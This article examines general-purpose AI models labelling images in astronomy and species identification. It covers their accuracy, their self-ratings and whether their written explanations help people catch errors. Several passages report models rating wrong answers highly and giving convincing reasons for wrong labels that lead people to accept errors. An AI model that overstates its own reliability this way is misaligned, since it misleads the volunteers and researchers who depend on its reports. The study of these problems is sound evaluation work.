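Most of the models described so far learned one task from thousands of labelled examples. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can label an image from written instructions and perhaps a few examples, so a small project can use one without training its own model. They also aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, unlike Gravity Spy's classifier, which labelled new glitches as Whistles.

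These models can also write a reason for each label. The reason gives volunteers something else to check, but a well-written one can make a wrong label more convincing.

### Real events and false alarms in the night sky

*Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini on the search for transients, objects in the sky that appear, disappear or change in brightness, such as exploding stars. Software subtracts an older reference image from a new image of the same patch of sky. The resulting difference image shows what has changed, but many apparent changes are "bogus", caused by cosmic rays, misaligned images or faults in the camera.

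For each of three telescope surveys, the team gave the model instructions and 15 examples. Each example had three images, the right label and a short explanation by astronomers. In one, the astronomers explained that a streak of bright pixels was probably a cosmic ray, because a real source would look round. The model then labelled about 7,200 sets of images "real" or "bogus" and explained each answer.

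| Survey | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS | 93.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| MeerLICHT | 98.7% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| ATLAS | 94.5% | 88.5% | 91.9% |

Specialised networks are commonly more than 98% accurate at this task, so Gemini made at least three times as many errors as they do. But those networks need far more labelled examples. On MeerLICHT, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points when it was given six examples instead of 15, and by about 7 points when it was given three.

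Most of the MeerLICHT errors were false alarms. The published scores imply that the model labelled about 11% of the bogus candidates as real. If only one in 100 candidates were real, fewer than one in ten of those the model labelled as real would be, and volunteers would spend most of their time rejecting false alarms.

The model also took several seconds per candidate, whereas a specialised network takes milliseconds. Stoppa and colleagues considered the general model impractical for the Vera Rubin Observatory, which should produce about 10 million alerts a night. They suggested using a fast network first and the general model only for interesting or ambiguous cases.

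### Rating the explanations

Twelve astronomers rated 200 of the MeerLICHT explanations from 0 (completely invented) to 5 (a perfect match with the images). The average rating was above 4, and the astronomers agreed completely on about 120 of them. Explanations for wrong labels tended to get lower ratings. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped astronomers notice wrong labels, because no group saw the labels alone.

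Gemini then rated its own explanations on the same scale, and low ratings were again more common when the label was wrong. The team doesn't report what share of the errors got low ratings, so it isn't clear how many errors a project would miss if people checked only low-rated answers.

The researchers used the low-rated answers to find difficult cases and added some of them to the examples. Accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to 96.7%, which halved the number of errors. This took only two extra examples, according to the talk slides *Multimodal LLMs* (Stoppa, 2026). The true gain may be smaller if the team chose the examples from the images it used to measure accuracy.

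About six months later, the team repeated the test with new sets of 15 examples, and accuracy was 96.2% without the extra cases. Google had updated the model without changing its name. This update helped, but another could make the labels worse, so a project would have to measure its error rates again after each update. It would also need to update what it tells volunteers about its use of AI.

### Whether models recognise their own errors

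Self-ratings were less useful in a harder astronomy test. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to sort 1,500 alerts into five classes: bogus, asteroid, supernova, variable star and active galactic nucleus (the bright centre of a galaxy with a feeding black hole). The models received the same three kinds of image, plus measurements such as brightness. Across 13 combinations of model and settings, accuracy ranged from 8% to 61%. A group of human experts scored 31% on a small subset.

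In 11 of the 13 runs, the model gave its own reasoning an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 on more than 90% of alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average self-rating, 4.89, but was right only 42% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning off had the ratings that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Turning extended reasoning on raised its accuracy from 49% to 61%, but its ratings became almost uniformly high and no longer helped identify errors.

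Chen and colleagues also gave some models a second try at 35 alerts on which they had reported low confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected some of its mistakes without changing any right answers. GPT-5.4 in its high-reasoning mode also corrected some mistakes, but it changed nearly one in five of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its ratings of its own answers but changed no labels. A project that switches models, or even settings, therefore can't assume that its method for finding doubtful labels will still work.

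*Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 1,650 Zooniverse volunteers searching for faint dwarf galaxies. Each candidate received 25 volunteer votes, and the model got nearly the same instructions as the volunteers. On candidates where at least 85% of volunteers agreed, the model had 95% precision and 89% recall, measured against the volunteers' answer. It agreed with them less often on ambiguous candidates, where a useful confidence score would have helped most.

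The model marked only 135 of its 12,599 "dwarf" labels as high confidence, too few to be very useful. The researchers also ran it ten times on each of 4,000 candidates to see whether its answers changed. Among candidates it called "dwarf" equally often, the share of volunteer votes varied widely, so repeating the question didn't solve the problem either.

### Asking volunteers to judge the explanations

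The astronomers in Stoppa's study gave their ratings through *AI on Trial*, a project built with Zooniverse's public tools but not yet an official Zooniverse project. It asks volunteers to decide whether the model's explanation matches the three images. It also asks them to judge whether the "interest" level, which indicates how much the event deserves another look, fits the model's description, even if that description is wrong.

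The project is designed to have 15 people judge each of 200 sets of images, but its statistics page lists it as not launched, with none of the 3,000 planned classifications complete. There appear to be no published results from volunteers as of December 2026.

Results from these questions would mainly show whether the explanations match the images. An explanation can describe a bright dot correctly but give the wrong reason for it. To test whether explanations help volunteers catch errors, the project could show some volunteers only the label and others the label with its explanation, then compare how many wrong labels each group rejects.

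### An animal outside its range

*Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a mistake from a camera-trap survey in Colombia in May 2026. The conservation team used ChatGPT for preliminary identifications, and one prompt named the country and described a small mammal's posture, face and tail. The model suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama. An expert identified the animal as *Metachirus myosuros*, a small marsupial.

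The user also mentioned possible banding in the prompt, and *Bassariscus* has a ringed tail, so the description may have contributed to the mistake. A list of Colombian mammals would have ruled out the suggestion. iNaturalist's software uses a separate model to adjust its suggestions for location, but a general-purpose model may treat a place name as one more clue.

Paez Salamanca then tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 Research Grade photographs from iNaturalist, with 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. All were of species that live in Colombia, though the photographs could have been taken anywhere. In the prompt, Paez Salamanca told the model that the animal had been seen in Colombia and required it to give a family, genus and species, even if it was unsure.

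Only 9.5% of the model's species names were right. Accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles and 17.2% for mammals, but below 5% for the other groups. These figures don't measure the model's accuracy on ordinary Colombian photographs, because the sampling gave rare animals much more weight than a typical survey would. The model also had no option to decline or to give only a genus.

The model's confidence rating was "medium" for 84% of the photographs. At most 11% of those answers could have been right, even if they included every right answer the model gave.

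The errors were more common for species with few public photographs and, among mammals and reptiles, for recently described species. Tests with Claude and Gemini showed similar patterns. Some wrong labels were also far from the right one. In a typical fish family, about 19% of wrong labels named an animal that wasn't a fish.

It is less certain how much having few photographs affects accuracy. The study estimates 41% accuracy for mammals with photograph counts near the bottom of the range, more than twice the overall figure for mammals, even though accuracy is supposed to rise with the number of photographs. The estimates give more weight to higher-confidence answers, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

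The pattern is still a problem for surveys meant to find rare species. In an interview for Kyoseva's *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (2026), Paez Salamanca warned that a rare animal could go unnoticed if the model mistakes it for a more familiar one. The study recommends letting the model decline to answer, checking its suggestions against lists of local species, and sending rare or newly described animals to experts.

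### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A model can write a plausible reason for a wrong label, and that reason may not describe how the model reached its answer. A volunteer who doesn't know the species may have no other basis for judging the label.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people judge AI answers to difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants were high school graduates who were unlikely to be able to solve the problems, with 25 in each group. Everyone judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument for it or arguments both for and against it.

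*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports another test, on verbal logic questions, with 20 people per group. The table compares these results with those from the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

| Task and type of explanation | Right answers accepted, without → with | Wrong answers caught, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices, reasons for the advice | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
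| Exam problems, argument for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Exam problems, arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
| Verbal logic, reasons for the answer | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

In the last row, catching a wrong answer also meant choosing the right one.

Explanations made people accept more right answers in every case, but their effect on wrong answers varied. Chance could easily explain the small fall in the used-car experiment and both changes in the exam experiment, where each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, however, the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4.

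The verbal logic experiment is the best evidence that explanations can help. People who saw the AI's reasons answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 60% for the AI alone. Those who saw the reasons still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. People who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability the AI gave each option, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a smaller study of similar puzzles, seeing an explanation after the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate.

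One possible reason for the difference is that people can check an argument about a written question against its text, but with a picture they first have to work out which shapes the words refer to. Labelling photographs may be more like the visual puzzles, although a simple claim such as "the reference image shows no source" is easy to check.

Results from other research are also mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with AI more, whether or not it was right. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. Most often the maps made no difference to people's performance, but in some studies people did better with them and in others they did worse.

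*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested written explanations and saliency maps in a medical setting. Written explanations led people to rely too much on the AI, but combining them with saliency maps was the most useful approach. When the AI was wrong, correct information in its explanation could mislead people into accepting its answer. A volunteer may therefore confirm that an animal has the long tail and triangular face the model describes, without realising that another species has them too.

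### Choosing what to show volunteers

An explanation that hides some errors can still reduce their total number. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and reviewers behave like the people in the exam experiment. The error equation gives these totals:

| What reviewers see | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54 | 356 | 410 |
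| Argument for the answer | 58 | 234 | 292 |
| Arguments for and against | 47 | 291 | 338 |

Reviewers shown the one-sided argument accept the most wrong labels, but their total errors are the lowest because they reject fewer right ones. At these rates, arguments on both sides would give a lower total only if the model were right less than about 64% of the time. All three totals are well above the model's 100 errors, so these reviewers shouldn't change its labels. Volunteers who know the subject should do much better, but a project would have to test the explanations on them to know which kind works best.

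Volunteers may find evidence they can check more useful than a longer argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the evidence behind an AI's answer mattered most to people, though they also found explanations useful for spotting where the answer might be unreliable. For a species label, the evidence could be a range map and photographs of similar animals. A range map would have shown that *Bassariscus sumichrasti* doesn't live in Colombia, however well the model's description seemed to fit the animal.
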